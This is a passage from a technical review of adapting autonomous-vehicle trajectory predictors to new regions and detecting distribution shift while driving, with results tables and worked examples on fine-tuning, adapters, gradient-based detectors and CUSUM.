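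| Only what the vehicle has just observed | Keep training while driving |
| Scenes without the motion that followed | Make source and target scenes look alike to the network |
| None | Change the coordinates, or add a simple rule-based predictor |

Labels are easy to obtain in motion prediction, because the label is the path that a road user took, which a recording captures within seconds. Kothari, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Style Transfer*, therefore consider methods for unlabelled data a poor fit for the problem and concentrate on learning from few examples. However, *RoCA* (2025), on end-to-end driving, points out that large driving logs take work to process, so the true paths may not be available just after a drive.

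The usual method for unlabelled data is to align features. As *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains, the network trains on labelled source scenes while a second objective makes its internal features similar for source and target scenes. This can help with a covariate shift. But scenes without their futures contain no information about $p(y \mid x)$, so a predictor cannot learn from them that drivers in the target country wait at a red light. Alignment could even make predictions worse by removing the features that distinguish the two countries.

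The evidence for alignment is also modest. *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning* (Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone, 2022) compared predictors on 20 transfers between pedestrian scenes. T-GNN, which aligns features, had an average error of 0.96 metres, while the paper's own predictor had an error of 0.63 metres without any adaptation or target data. The two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison mainly suggests that the choice of predictor can matter more than alignment.

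### From Waymo's data to simulated German roads

Ullrich and colleagues compared several ways of retraining MTR for the same move. The source was Waymo's dataset, with 487,005 training scenes. The target was 190,933 scenes on German roads, simulated in CarMaker, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. Vehicles make up 70% of road users in the Waymo data and 100% in the target data.

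Three models started from random weights, and one trained on Waymo's data, one on the target data and one on both. Four others started from the Waymo model and then trained on the target data. In the first of these, all the weights could change (full fine-tuning). In the second, only the encoder could change, and in the third, only the decoder. The fourth kept all the old weights fixed and trained added attention layers. The encoder, which converts tracks and map into lists of numbers, holds 8% of MTR's parameters, and the decoder holds the other 92%.

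| Training | Target mAP | Target minADE | Target miss rate | Source mAP | Source minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo only | 0.295 | 1.53 m | 31.5% | 0.397 | 0.89 m |
| Target only | 0.208 | 2.41 m | 47.2% | 0.092 | 4.67 m |
| Both together | 0.239 | 1.95 m | 39.2% | 0.329 | 0.89 m |
| Waymo, then target: all weights | 0.661 | 0.65 m | 7.8% | 0.177 | 1.93 m |
| Waymo, then target: encoder | 0.497 | 0.83 m | 16.7% | 0.193 | 1.88 m |
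| Waymo, then target: decoder | 0.441 | 0.96 m | 18.0% | 0.189 | 1.60 m |
| Waymo, then target: added layers | 0.379 | 1.23 m | 26.8% | 0.193 | 1.45 m |

Full fine-tuning more than doubled the unadapted model's mAP on the target data and cut its miss rate by three quarters. Tuning only the encoder gave the second-best results and took noticeably less training time, so Ullrich and colleagues suggest it for companies that must adapt a predictor to many settings.

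A gain this large is unlikely on a real German street. The fine-tuned model scored far higher on the simulated scenes than the Waymo model did on Waymo's own scenes, and Ullrich and colleagues attribute this difference to the simulator's simpler traffic. The test scenes also came from the same simulator as the training scenes, so the model only had to learn how vehicles move in CarMaker.

### Why fine-tuning erases old skills

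Fine-tuning more than halved the model's mAP on Waymo's data, from 0.397 to 0.177, and its miss rate there rose from 17% to 40%. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L_T$, where $L_T$ is the loss on the target data and $\eta$ is a small step size. The loss on the source data then changes by about

$$\Delta L_S \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_S \cdot \nabla L_T$$

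When the gradients of the source and target losses point in similar directions, a fine-tuning step that lowers the target loss also lowers the source loss. When they point in opposite directions, the step raises the source loss, and fine-tuning doesn't correct this because its loss no longer includes source scenes.

The German scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists, so nothing in the second round of training preserved MTR's ability to predict them. Worse predictions for these road users may explain part of the drop on Waymo's data. The target test contains only vehicles, so it does not measure this loss. A company that looked only at the target scores could release a predictor with an excellent mAP and much worse forecasts for pedestrians.

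Freezing part of the network did not prevent forgetting, and all four adapted models ended with a source mAP between 0.177 and 0.193. However, the model with added layers keeps every original weight, so removing those layers restores the Waymo model exactly. A company can therefore switch between the two versions.

Another remedy is to keep some old examples and train on them alongside the new ones:

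$$L = L_T + \lambda L_M$$

Here $L_M$ is the loss on the stored examples and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. *H2C* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a small, selected memory of this kind for motion prediction and reduced forgetting by only 22.71% on average. A company that owns all its source data can mix in as much of it as it likes, rather than just a small memory.

### Can one model serve several settings?

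Ullrich and colleagues conclude from the joint model's poor result that a single model for several settings is not currently realistic. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because the models that started from random weights seem to have trained badly.

The clearest sign is that the model trained only on target data did worse on the target than a model trained without any. A lack of scenes probably doesn't explain this, since Feng and colleagues' MTR, trained on only 32,000 nuScenes examples, beat the Waymo-trained version on nuScenes.

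A more likely cause is the batch size, the number of scenes the network processes before each weight update. Ullrich and colleagues used a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so they cut the batch size from the recommended 80 to 1, and the initial learning rate from 0.0001 to about 0.000012. Each target scene contains one path to predict, so each update was based on a single road user. A Waymo scene contains four to five on average. The target-only model also made only about 4 million updates in its 30 passes through the data, compared with 14.6 million for the Waymo model. Even the Waymo model had a minADE of 0.89 metres, well above the original MTR's 0.61. Noisy updates did less harm to fine-tuning because it started from weights that already worked.

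The joint model also started from random weights, and its training data were unbalanced. Target scenes made up 22% of the joint training set but contained only about 6% of the paths to predict.

*SimpliHuMoN* (2026), a predictor of human motion, offers one way to correct such an imbalance. Each training batch comes from one dataset, and every dataset supplies the same number of batches, so the largest cannot dominate.

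Joint training has worked elsewhere, for example with Feng and colleagues' MTR, so one network can work on several recorded datasets, at least when it is trained on data from each. A fairer test of Ullrich and colleagues' conclusion would start from the Waymo weights, use larger and balanced batches, and include each scene's country as an input to the network.

### Which weights to retrain

Park, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *COTTA*, moved QCNet from American data to Korean roads. They recommend freezing the encoder and tuning the decoder, which gave the best balance of accuracy and training time and an error more than 66% lower than that of a model trained from scratch.

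The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Park, Lim and colleagues did not try tuning the encoder alone. In Ullrich and colleagues' experiment, tuning the decoder also gave a minFDE 67% lower than training from scratch (1.73 metres, down from 5.27), and tuning the encoder lowered it slightly more. Both percentages also depend on how well the model trained from scratch performed.

Which part of a predictor it is best to adapt probably depends on what has changed. Kothari and colleagues tested this with a network that has separate encoders for the scene and for past motion. When they moved it from cars to trucks at the same junction, adapting only the motion encoder worked best, and adapting the scene encoder as well made the result worse. When they moved it to pedestrians at a new junction, adapting the scene encoder and the layers that combine the two encoders' outputs worked best.

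### Small added modules

With only a few target tracks, full fine-tuning can fit the peculiarities of those tracks. Kothari and colleagues limit this by freezing the network and adding a small module beside each encoder layer. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

$$h' = Wh + BAh$$

The matrix $A$ reduces $h$ to a few numbers, and $B$ expands them again. If the input and output each have 256 numbers, $W$ has 65,536 weights, while $A$ and $B$ together have 1,536 when $A$ reduces $h$ to three numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted network initially makes the same predictions as the original.

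Kothari and colleagues tested the modules on two moves, from pedestrians to cyclists on a university campus and from pedestrians at three junctions to those at another. The table gives the final error of the best of 20 paths, in pixels of the overhead video:

| Target tracks for training | Cyclists: full fine-tuning | Cyclists: modules | New junction: full fine-tuning | New junction: modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
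| None | 58 | 58 | 33 | 33 |
| 10 | 57 | 50 | 28 | 25 |
| 20 | 53 | 46 | 25 | 22 |
| 30 | 46 | 42 | 23 | 20 |

The modules did better in every case, but the method needs more target data than the first column shows. For the cyclists, Kothari and colleagues used another 80 target tracks for validation, including deciding when to stop training. A company with only ten tracks could not do this.

They also adapted a model to an unseen route in the Lyft dataset, where it steered the recording vehicle for 25 seconds. With 8 batches of 64 frames, the error was 29.4 metres with modules and 41.8 metres with full fine-tuning. With 36 batches, the error was 25.1 metres with modules and 31.8 metres with full fine-tuning, so the modules' advantage shrank as the data grew.

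Wang, Messaoud and colleagues (2024) report in *Forecast-PEFT* that added modules and learned inputs gave higher accuracy than full fine-tuning while training about 17% as many parameters. With such modules, a company operating in many cities can store one shared network and a small module for each city, and can add a city without changing the predictor for the others.

### Updating only the last layer

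Ivanovic and colleagues prepare the predictor for adaptation while it is still training on source data. Its last layer is a linear regression, in which the network's earlier layers supply the features $\Phi(x)$ and the weights $w$ are uncertain:

$$y = \Phi(x)\,w + \varepsilon$$

After each observation, the weights move towards the value that would have predicted it correctly:

$$w \leftarrow w + K\,(y - \Phi(x)w), \qquad K = S\Phi^\top(\Phi S\Phi^\top + \Sigma)^{-1}$$

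$S$ is the uncertainty about the weights and $\Sigma$ is the variance of the noise $\varepsilon$. Suppose there is one weight, with a value of 1 and a variance of 0.04, and the feature is 10 metres. The predictor predicts that the car will move 10 metres, but it moves 8. If the noise variance is 1, then $K = 0.4/5 = 0.08$, the weight falls to 0.84, and the next forecast is 8.4 metres. If the noise variance is 16, the weight falls only to 0.96, because noise could easily explain the 2-metre error.

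During source training, meta-learning runs these last-layer updates on part of a drive, scores the predictions that follow, and adjusts the earlier layers to make the updates more useful. When Ivanovic and colleagues moved the predictor from nuScenes to Lyft, it gave the true paths a higher probability after 200 target samples than a fully fine-tuned predictor did. Making 100 last-layer updates and then switching to ordinary fine-tuning worked better still.

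Some of this gain came from correcting a difference in sampling rate. The nuScenes data have two positions per second and the Lyft data have ten, so the unadapted predictor forecast motion that was much too fast. Resampling the data could fix that without any learning.

### Learning from tracks just observed

A vehicle can also adapt its predictor while driving, because a few seconds after each prediction it has seen what happened. *T4P* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) uses each observation to train the network to correct its forecast, as in normal training, and to fill in parts of the tracks and lanes that the method has hidden. The network also keeps a short list of numbers for each road user, which training adjusts while that road user stays in view.

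The table gives minADE over six predicted paths. The results in the third column come from Park, Jeong and colleagues, who tested Ivanovic and colleagues' method themselves. INTERACTION is a dataset of driving scenes from several countries.

| Move | No adaptation | Last-layer updates | T4P |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION to Lyft, 3 s ahead | 1.39 m | 1.04 m | 0.39 m |
| INTERACTION to nuScenes, 3 s | 1.05 m | 1.15 m | 0.54 m |
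| nuScenes to Waymo, 3 s | 0.43 m | 0.76 m | 0.34 m |
| nuScenes to Lyft, 6 s | 1.12 m | 1.46 m | 0.78 m |
| Waymo to Lyft, 6 s | 0.62 m | 0.98 m | 0.55 m |
| Waymo to nuScenes, 6 s | 1.15 m | 1.50 m | 1.00 m |

Last-layer updates did worse than no adaptation in five of the six moves. The updates helped every time, but the regression layer had already made the predictor much less accurate. Park, Jeong and colleagues had put that layer into a different network from the one it was designed for, so the result is a reason to be cautious about that combination, but it doesn't show that the method itself is poor.

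Training the predictor to fill in hidden parts of the scene as well as to forecast allowed more of the network to be adapted without increasing the error. In the transfer from nuScenes to Lyft, training on forecasts alone gave an error of 0.86 metres when only the decoder was adapted and 0.94 metres when the whole network was. With both tasks, the error fell from 0.86 to 0.78 metres. The method ran at the required ten frames a second on a workstation graphics card.

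There are several obstacles to using this in a vehicle. A 6-second forecast can't be checked until 6 seconds later, by which time many oncoming cars have gone. The experiment used the datasets' labels as the truth, whereas a vehicle would train on its own tracker's output, including its errors. The weights also change during the drive, so the model on the road is no longer the one the company tested.

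A method that does not change the predictor's weights avoids that last problem. *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context* (2025) describes a pedestrian predictor that receives a few examples from the new place with each scene, as a user might give examples to a language model.

### When there are no target data

A company can reduce some shifts before it has any recordings, for example by describing positions relative to the road. In Frenet coordinates, $s$ is the distance along the lane's centreline and $d$ is the sideways distance from it. Suppose a car follows a bend with a radius of 50 metres at 10 metres per second. After 3 seconds, it is 28.2 metres ahead of its starting point and 8.7 metres to the side. In Frenet coordinates, it has moved 30 metres along the lane and 0 metres sideways, as it would on a straight road.

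Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, choose the centreline that best matches the position and shape of the car's past track. To test the method, they grouped scenes from the original Argoverse dataset by road shape, trained on seven groups and held out three. The table gives minFDE:

| Predictor | Ordinary, seen roads | Ordinary, held-out roads | Frenet, seen roads | Frenet, held-out roads |
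|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1.39 m | 3.75 m | 1.72 m | 2.02 m |
| WIMP | 1.12 m | 1.25 m | 1.13 m | 1.15 m |
| LaneGCN | 1.10 m | 1.16 m | 1.10 m | 1.12 m |
| HiVT | 1.21 m | 1.38 m | 1.24 m | 1.26 m |

For the three neural networks, the new coordinates removed most of the loss in performance on held-out roads and reduced it only slightly on familiar ones. However, the held-out roads came from the same dataset, so the drivers and sensors had not changed. The method also depends on choosing the right centreline, which is hard before a junction, where the lanes for turning and going straight may still overlap.

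Another way is to start from a simple forecast. In *Towards Single Source Domain Generalisation in Trajectory Prediction*, Huang, Tompkins and colleagues (2023) assume that each pedestrian keeps walking at a constant velocity, and train the network to predict only the correction to that forecast. If people walk faster in the new place, the simple forecast covers more distance, so the network does not have to learn a new speed.

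Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, keep the two kinds of forecast separate. They train a second network, the router, to choose between MTR and constant velocity. Its training examples include MTR's poor predictions from early in training, so it sees many cases in which constant velocity is better. These are the minADE results:

| Predictor | Waymo to Argoverse | Argoverse to Waymo |
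|---|---|---|
| MTR trained on the target | 0.41 m | 0.75 m |
| MTR trained on the source | 6.85 m | 5.03 m |
| Constant velocity | 3.27 m | 6.57 m |
| Router | 3.05 m | 4.41 m |

The router beat both of its components in both directions, but it remained far behind an MTR trained on the target. Its error in each scene can't be lower than that of the better of the two forecasts. MTR's error on Argoverse is also suspiciously large, at 17 times that of the version trained there. Feng and colleagues found a loss of only 75% on a similar move, measured with a different score, so a mismatch in data format may have caused much of the failure here. A simple fallback helps protect against such faults, but it would also replace several possible paths with one straight line at a junction where cars often turn.

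### A procedure for adapting a predictor

1. Divide the target recordings by drive and by place before any training. Keep some districts entirely for the final test, and use separate drives for training and for choosing settings.
2. Check the sampling rate, units, coordinates and map format. Then test the unadapted predictor and a constant-velocity forecast. If constant velocity wins, look for a conversion error before retraining.
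3. Fine-tune from the source weights, once on target data alone and once with source data mixed in. If there are few target tracks, try added modules as well. For a predictor with fixed goals, such as MTR, recompute the goals from the combined data.
4. Repeat the training with a quarter, half and all of the target drives. If the error is still falling at the end, more recordings will probably help.
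5. Test every version on the source data again, and report each type of road user separately. If the target recordings contain few pedestrians, collect more before relying on the pedestrian scores.
6. Use one model if it performs about as well in each setting as a separately adapted one. Otherwise, keep separate versions or modules, select them by the vehicle's location, and test what happens when the vehicle crosses from one area to another.
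7. Save the scenes that the predictor handles badly in use and add them to the next round of training, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Repeat the source and target tests after each update, because a later round can also erase skills that an earlier one added.

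## Detecting a shift while driving

However well engineers adapt a predictor, it will encounter scenes unlike its training data, such as the first snow of the winter. A runtime detector scores every scene while the vehicle drives and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors use only the tracks and the map. Others wait a few seconds and compare each forecast with what the road user actually did.

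### Four ways to score a scene

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their predictions should differ more in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones. Malinin and colleagues used ensembles as the baseline for Shifts, their dataset of standard and shifted scenes. Each network generates ten possible paths for a road user, and every network then calculates the probability of each path. One version of the confidence score averages a path's log probabilities across the networks. Another also subtracts their standard deviation, so that disagreement lowers the score.

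Density methods work with the numbers inside a single network. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, used a predictor whose encoder summarises each road user's situation in a list $h$ of 128 numbers. They fitted a mixture of six bell-shaped distributions to these lists on the training data. The score of a new scene is

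$$-\log \sum_{c=1}^{6} \phi_c\, N_c(h)$$

where $N_c$ is one of the six distributions and $\phi_c$ its weight. The score is high when $h$ falls where the training data had few examples.

Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a track into a few numbers and rebuild it. If the network has only learned from normal tracks, it should rebuild unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error is used as a score of how unusual a track is. However, a normal track can also be hard to rebuild if it is complicated.

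Gradient methods measure how much a network's weights would have to change to fit a scene better. Training has fitted the network to familiar scenes, so unfamiliar ones should produce larger gradients. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) write that, as far as they know, *Forecasting the Past* is the first work to apply this idea to motion prediction.

The table gives the AUROC on the Shifts evaluation data, which is the probability that a random shifted scene scores higher than a random normal one:

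| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50% |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 50.0% |
| Ensembles of five networks | 50.9–52.1% |
| Single networks with the same score | 51.8–52.8% |
| Density of internal features | 56.8% |
| Gradient size | 71.0% |

Using five networks instead of one made the forecasts more accurate but did not improve detection of the shift. Malinin and colleagues suggest that this may be because every scene already has a lot of uncertainty, which may hide the extra uncertainty of being in a new place. For example, nobody can be sure which way a driver will turn at a T-junction, whether in Moscow or in Tel Aviv.

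Wiederer and colleagues also reported 59.3% for a version of their predictor that gives every path the same fixed spread. The gradient method improves on that result by about 12 points instead of 14, which is still large.

### Predicting the past

A predictor's loss depends on the true future, which the vehicle does not yet know. De Vita and colleagues get around this by predicting something that has already happened:

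1. Take a trained predictor and freeze its encoder, so that its normal forecasts stay exactly the same.
2. Split each observed track in half. A Shifts track has 25 positions over 5 seconds, which gives 12 positions and then 13. Interpolate each half to the length that the network expects.
3. Train a new decoder on normal scenes to predict the second half from the encoder's summary of the first half and the map. Like the original decoder, it outputs several possible paths with probabilities and spreads.
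4. On the road, run the encoder and the new decoder on the first half of the track. Compute the loss against the second half, which the vehicle has already observed.
5. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to $h_L$, the numbers that enter the decoder's last layer. The length of the gradient is the score:

$$S = \lVert \nabla_{h_L} L_{\text{past}} \rVert_2$$

The table shows how the result depends on the training task and on which quantity serves as the score:

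| Training task | Loss | Gradient at last layer | Gradient at encoder's output | Gradient of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the whole track | 50.0% | 50.6% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Fill in random gaps | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Predict the second half | 51.0% | 71.3% | 60.2% | 58.7% |

It seems odd that the gradient of a loss can be informative when the loss itself is at chance level. One possible reason is that they treat confidence differently. Suppose the decoder forecasts a single position with an error $e$ and a predicted spread $\sigma$. Leaving out a constant, the loss and the size of its gradient with respect to the forecast position are

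$$L = \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu}\right| = \frac{e}{\sigma^2}$$

An error of 1 metre with a spread of 1 metre gives a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of 1. An error of 0.41 metres with a spread of 0.2 metres gives about the same loss, but a gradient of about 10. The gradient is therefore much more sensitive than the loss to forecasts that were confident but slightly wrong.

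The result also depends heavily on which layer's gradient is used. With the gradient of all the weights, predicting the past is barely better than rebuilding the track. If De Vita and colleagues chose the last layer because it did best on these scenes, 71% is probably somewhat optimistic for a new dataset.

They also tested the method on the original Argoverse dataset. They removed one kind of motion from the training data, trained a new predictor, and checked whether the detector could pick out the missing kind:

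| Motion removed from training | Best of three other detectors | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| Top speed above the median | 70.8% | 79.2% |

Here the shifted scenes often had smaller gradients than the normal ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. The results also varied more between training runs. De Vita and colleagues attribute both problems to poor training after the removal of so many tracks. The reversal matters because an engineer has to decide in advance whether high or low scores set off the alarm. If the engineer chooses the wrong direction, a detector that would have had an AUROC of 71% has one of 29%.

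In a simple driving simulator, the same score, taken one second before impact, separated collisions from safe drives with an AUROC of 96% to 99.9%. An autoencoder reached only 64% at the intersection, its hardest scenario. Spotting an imminent collision is much easier than recognising a new city, since cars about to collide are often already moving abnormally. The score took 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute, fast enough for a vehicle that updates its forecasts ten times a second.

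### What an AUROC of 71% means on the road

An engineer needs to know how many shifted scenes the detector catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. De Vita and colleagues do not report this, but one can estimate it by assuming that normal and shifted scenes both have normally distributed scores, with the same variance and with means $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$$

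where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An AUROC of 71% gives $d = 0.78$. To limit false alarms to 5% of normal scenes, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above their mean. The share of shifted scenes above this threshold is

$$1 - \Phi(1.645 - 0.78) \approx 0.19$$

The detector misses about four in five shifted scenes. If 1% of scenes are shifted, then 10,000 scenes include 100 shifted ones, and the detector catches 19 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900, so only 19 of its 514 alarms, or about 4%, are correct.

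The same calculation for other detectors, all with 5% false alarms, gives:

| AUROC | Shifted scenes caught | Correct alarms if 1% of scenes are shifted | Correct alarms if 50% are shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 6% | 1% | 54% |
| 56.8% | 8% | 2% | 62% |
| 71% | 19% | 4% | 80% |
| 79.2% | 31% | 6% | 86% |
| 95% | 75% | 13% | 94% |

If a vehicle scores one scene every ten seconds, a 5% false alarm rate produces 18 false alarms an hour. A higher threshold does not solve the problem because it also misses more shifted scenes. At an AUROC of 71%, cutting false alarms to 0.1% of normal scenes raises the share of alarms that are correct to about 10%, but the detector then catches only 1% of shifted scenes.

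The last column is closer to what a company faces when it has just moved to a new city, where many scenes may be shifted. The company can also average the scores over several scenes. For 25 independent scenes from the new city, the average is $0.78 \times \sqrt{25} = 3.9$ standard errors above normal, and a threshold with 5% false alarms would detect the shift 99% of the time. A detector that is nearly useless on one scene can therefore be quite good at detecting a shift across a whole district.

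### Adding up weak evidence

Sequential tests combine evidence as it arrives. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from the 1950s and has its roots in industrial quality control. It keeps a running total $W_t$ of the evidence for a change:

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest prediction error, $f$ is the distribution of errors in normal driving, and $g$ is their distribution after a shift. An error more likely under $g$ than under $f$ raises a running total, and one more likely under $f$ lowers it, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold $b$.

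As an example, suppose errors average 1 metre in normal driving and 2 metres after a shift, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1 metre in both cases. The logarithm then simplifies to $e_t - 1.5$. Here are six errors, with a threshold of 3:

| Error | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.8 m | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2.1 m | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2.6 m | +1.1 | 1.7 |
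| 1.9 m | +0.4 | 2.1 |
| 2.4 m | +0.9 | 3.0 (alarm) |

A detector that checks one error at a time and allows 5% false alarms would have a threshold of 2.645 metres, so none of these errors would set it off.

If the errors are independent, a threshold of $b$ provably gives an average of at least $e^b$ observations before a false alarm, and the average delay in detecting a real change is roughly $b/D$ observations. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the shifted errors from the normal ones, which is also the average evidence per observation after the change. In the example $D = 0.5$, so a threshold of 7 gives a delay of about 14 observations. With one observation a second, false alarms are at least 18 minutes apart on average. Raising the threshold to 15 extends that interval to more than 900 hours and only doubles the delay. But successive forecasts for the same car overlap, so their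 errors are not independent and false alarms could be more frequent in practice.

In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) tested CUSUM on two older predictors and three datasets: nuScenes, Chinese city traffic from ApolloScape and American motorway traffic from NGSIM. To create a shift, they slightly moved one of a car's past positions, choosing the change to increase the prediction error while keeping the track plausible. On ApolloScape, this raised the average error of one predictor, GRIP++, from 1.68 to 4.15 metres. In one published example, the shift began at observation 490 and the CUSUM total crossed a threshold of 7 at observation 504.

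They then compared several methods on the same data, with thresholds that gave each the same average time to a false alarm:

| Method | Delay in observations |
|---|---|
| CUSUM, both error distributions known | 3 |
| CUSUM, only the mean and variance of shifted errors known | 5 |
| CUSUM, only the mean and variance of both known | 8 |
| Comparison of each error with the recent average | 15 |
| Chi-square test | 50 |

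A company entering a new country does not know how large the prediction errors will be, so Guo and colleagues designed a version of the test that assumes only a minimum increase. When errors rose by 2.5, a test designed for an increase of 1 detected the change, but tests designed for 5 and 10 did not. If errors follow a bell curve, only values above the normal average by more than half the assumed increase count as evidence of a shift. A test designed for an increase of 5 therefore gains no evidence, on average, when errors rise by 2.5. This makes it safer to underestimate the increase than to overestimate it.

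Errors also vary in normal driving. They are larger in a busy city centre than on a motorway, so one threshold cannot suit both. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that normal errors fall into a low group and a high group, with 6% to 42% in the high group depending on the predictor and dataset. Their detector estimates which group each error belongs to and keeps a separate total and threshold for each group. In simulations where each level of error lasted for a while, this cut the detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 observations.

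Such a detector could also misclassify a real shift as an ordinary spell of difficult traffic if the shift only raises errors to the level of the high group. Some published delays come with very frequent false alarms. When Guo and Su varied how much information the detector had about the shifted errors, the delay ranged from 8.2 to 12.4 observations at a false alarm rate of about 0.035, which by their definition means one false alarm every 29 observations.

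A newer detector compares pairs of successive errors with the pairs that occur in normal driving, so it can also detect when errors start switching between low and high more often. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, report an AUROC of 84% to 93%, compared with 58% to 74% for methods that score one moment at a time. When set to catch 95% of the shifts, the new detector still had a false alarm rate of 24% to 39%. The algorithm as written checks for a change only after every 50 errors, yet Guo and Su report average delays of about 17. They may have used a sliding window, which they mention when discussing how much computation the method needs.

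These figures do not show that sequential tests are better than the gradient method, which scored 71%. The artificial shifts more than doubled the prediction error, which is what the sequential tests monitor. In the Shifts evaluation data, real changes of place and weather raised the average error of Wiederer and colleagues' predictor by only 20%. Navarro and colleagues point out that research on robustness to shift lacks a common test, because researchers choose their own kind of shift for each method.

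### An unusual scene or a wrong forecast

A predictor can forecast correctly in an unusual scene and fail in an ordinary one. Wiederer and colleagues used the same predictor to study how to detect both unusual scenes and prediction errors. In addition to using the density score, they trained a small network to estimate the size of each prediction error from the encoder's summary.

To test how well a score identifies bad forecasts, they sorted the forecasts by score and replaced them with the true paths, starting with the highest scores. The area under the curve of the remaining error is small if the worst forecasts go first:

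| Score | AUROC for detecting shift | Area under the error curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 0.536 |
| Density of internal features | 56.8% | 0.440 |
| Estimated prediction error | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| True prediction error | not reported | 0.190 |

The estimated error achieved 88% of the possible improvement over random order, but was almost useless for detecting a shift. The density score detected shifts better but achieved only 28% of that improvement. A vehicle can run both, since together they added only 0.14 milliseconds. De Vita and colleagues do not report how well their score identifies bad forecasts. The new decoder's loss was near chance at detecting the shift, which suggests that the shifted scenes were not much harder for it to predict. Some of the score's alarms may therefore concern scenes that the predictor handles well.

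No detector that uses only the input can recognise a pure conditional shift. If the same scenes occur equally often in both countries, any score computed from the scene has the same distribution in both, and the AUROC is exactly 50%. The same limit applies to the gradient method, because the second half of the past track is still part of the input.

Road users' next actions can reveal such a shift. In the earlier made-up example of turning on red, 60% of cars stopped at a red light turn in one country and 2% in the other. Suppose a predictor trained in the first country moves to the second, and the engineers run CUSUM with these two rates. Each car that stays stopped adds $\ln(0.98/0.40) \approx 0.90$ to the total, so eight in a row pass a threshold of 7. In the opposite move, each car that turns adds $\ln(0.60/0.02) \approx 3.4$, so three in a row are enough. The test is therefore faster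 in the second move, which is the more dangerous one. One vehicle may need hours to encounter eight cars that stay stopped, but a fleet can pool its observations.

Checking forecasts has the same drawbacks as training on them during a drive, because the true path becomes available late, if at all, and is recorded with tracking errors. The delays in the CUSUM experiments do not appear to include the wait for the true path. Comparing only the first second of each forecast would give an earlier but weaker signal. The vehicle may also change the outcome by braking.

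Many wrong forecasts are also harmless. For example, an automated vehicle need not change its plan when a car behind it turns off the road unexpectedly. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes a detector that calculates how each prediction error affects the planner's score for the vehicle's plan, and raises an alarm only for errors that matter to the plan. This should reduce needless alarms, but it ties the detector to a particular planner.

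### What the vehicle should do after an alarm

Researchers have written much less about how to respond to an alarm from these detectors. Malinin and colleagues suggest driving with extra caution or handing control to a human driver. Guo and colleagues also propose a handover, but a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to take over. Wiederer and colleagues leave open how a planner should use their scores, and Guo and Su leave safe fallback manoeuvres to future work.

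Stopping has risks of its own. Guo and colleagues describe a car that swerves slightly to avoid debris. The predictor wrongly forecasts that it will change lanes, the automated vehicle brakes suddenly, and the car behind may hit it. An emergency stop after every false alarm would create the same danger. If a share $p$ of alarms is correct, stopping is worthwhile only when

$$p \times \text{harm avoided} > (1-p) \times \text{harm of a needless stop}$$

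With $p = 4\%$, stopping is worthwhile only if a stop in a shifted scene avoids at least about 25 times as much harm as a needless stop causes. Few shifted scenes are likely to be that dangerous. Slowing down a little causes much less harm, so it can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false.

Guo and colleagues plan to develop a system with several alarm levels. One reasonable arrangement would match the response to the strength of the evidence:

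| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One scene has an unusual input | Save the recording and leave slightly larger gaps |
| Forecasts for one road user keep failing | Plan for a wider range of movements by that road user |
| A sequential test detects a change across many road users | Reduce speed, avoid difficult turns and alert remote staff |
| Several vehicles report the same change in one area | Route the fleet around the area until engineers have checked the predictor |

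The strongest responses come last because they depend on evidence that takes time to collect. A vehicle travelling at 11 metres per second and braking gently at 2 metres per second squared needs 5.5 seconds and 30 metres to stop. An alarm based on a failed 6-second forecast therefore usually comes too late to help in the situation that was forecast, but it can still make the vehicle drive more cautiously at the next junction.

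Vehicles in a fleet run the same software, so the company also has to plan for alarms in many of them at once. The first snowfall could set off detectors across the fleet within minutes, and if every vehicle responded by stopping in place, the fleet could block roads that snowploughs and ambulances need.

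## Bounding the error when the distribution has changed

An alarm from a runtime detector indicates that something has changed, but not how large the prediction errors may now be. Several theorems bound the error after a shift, but most require someone to supply a number for the size of the shift or an assumption about its kind.

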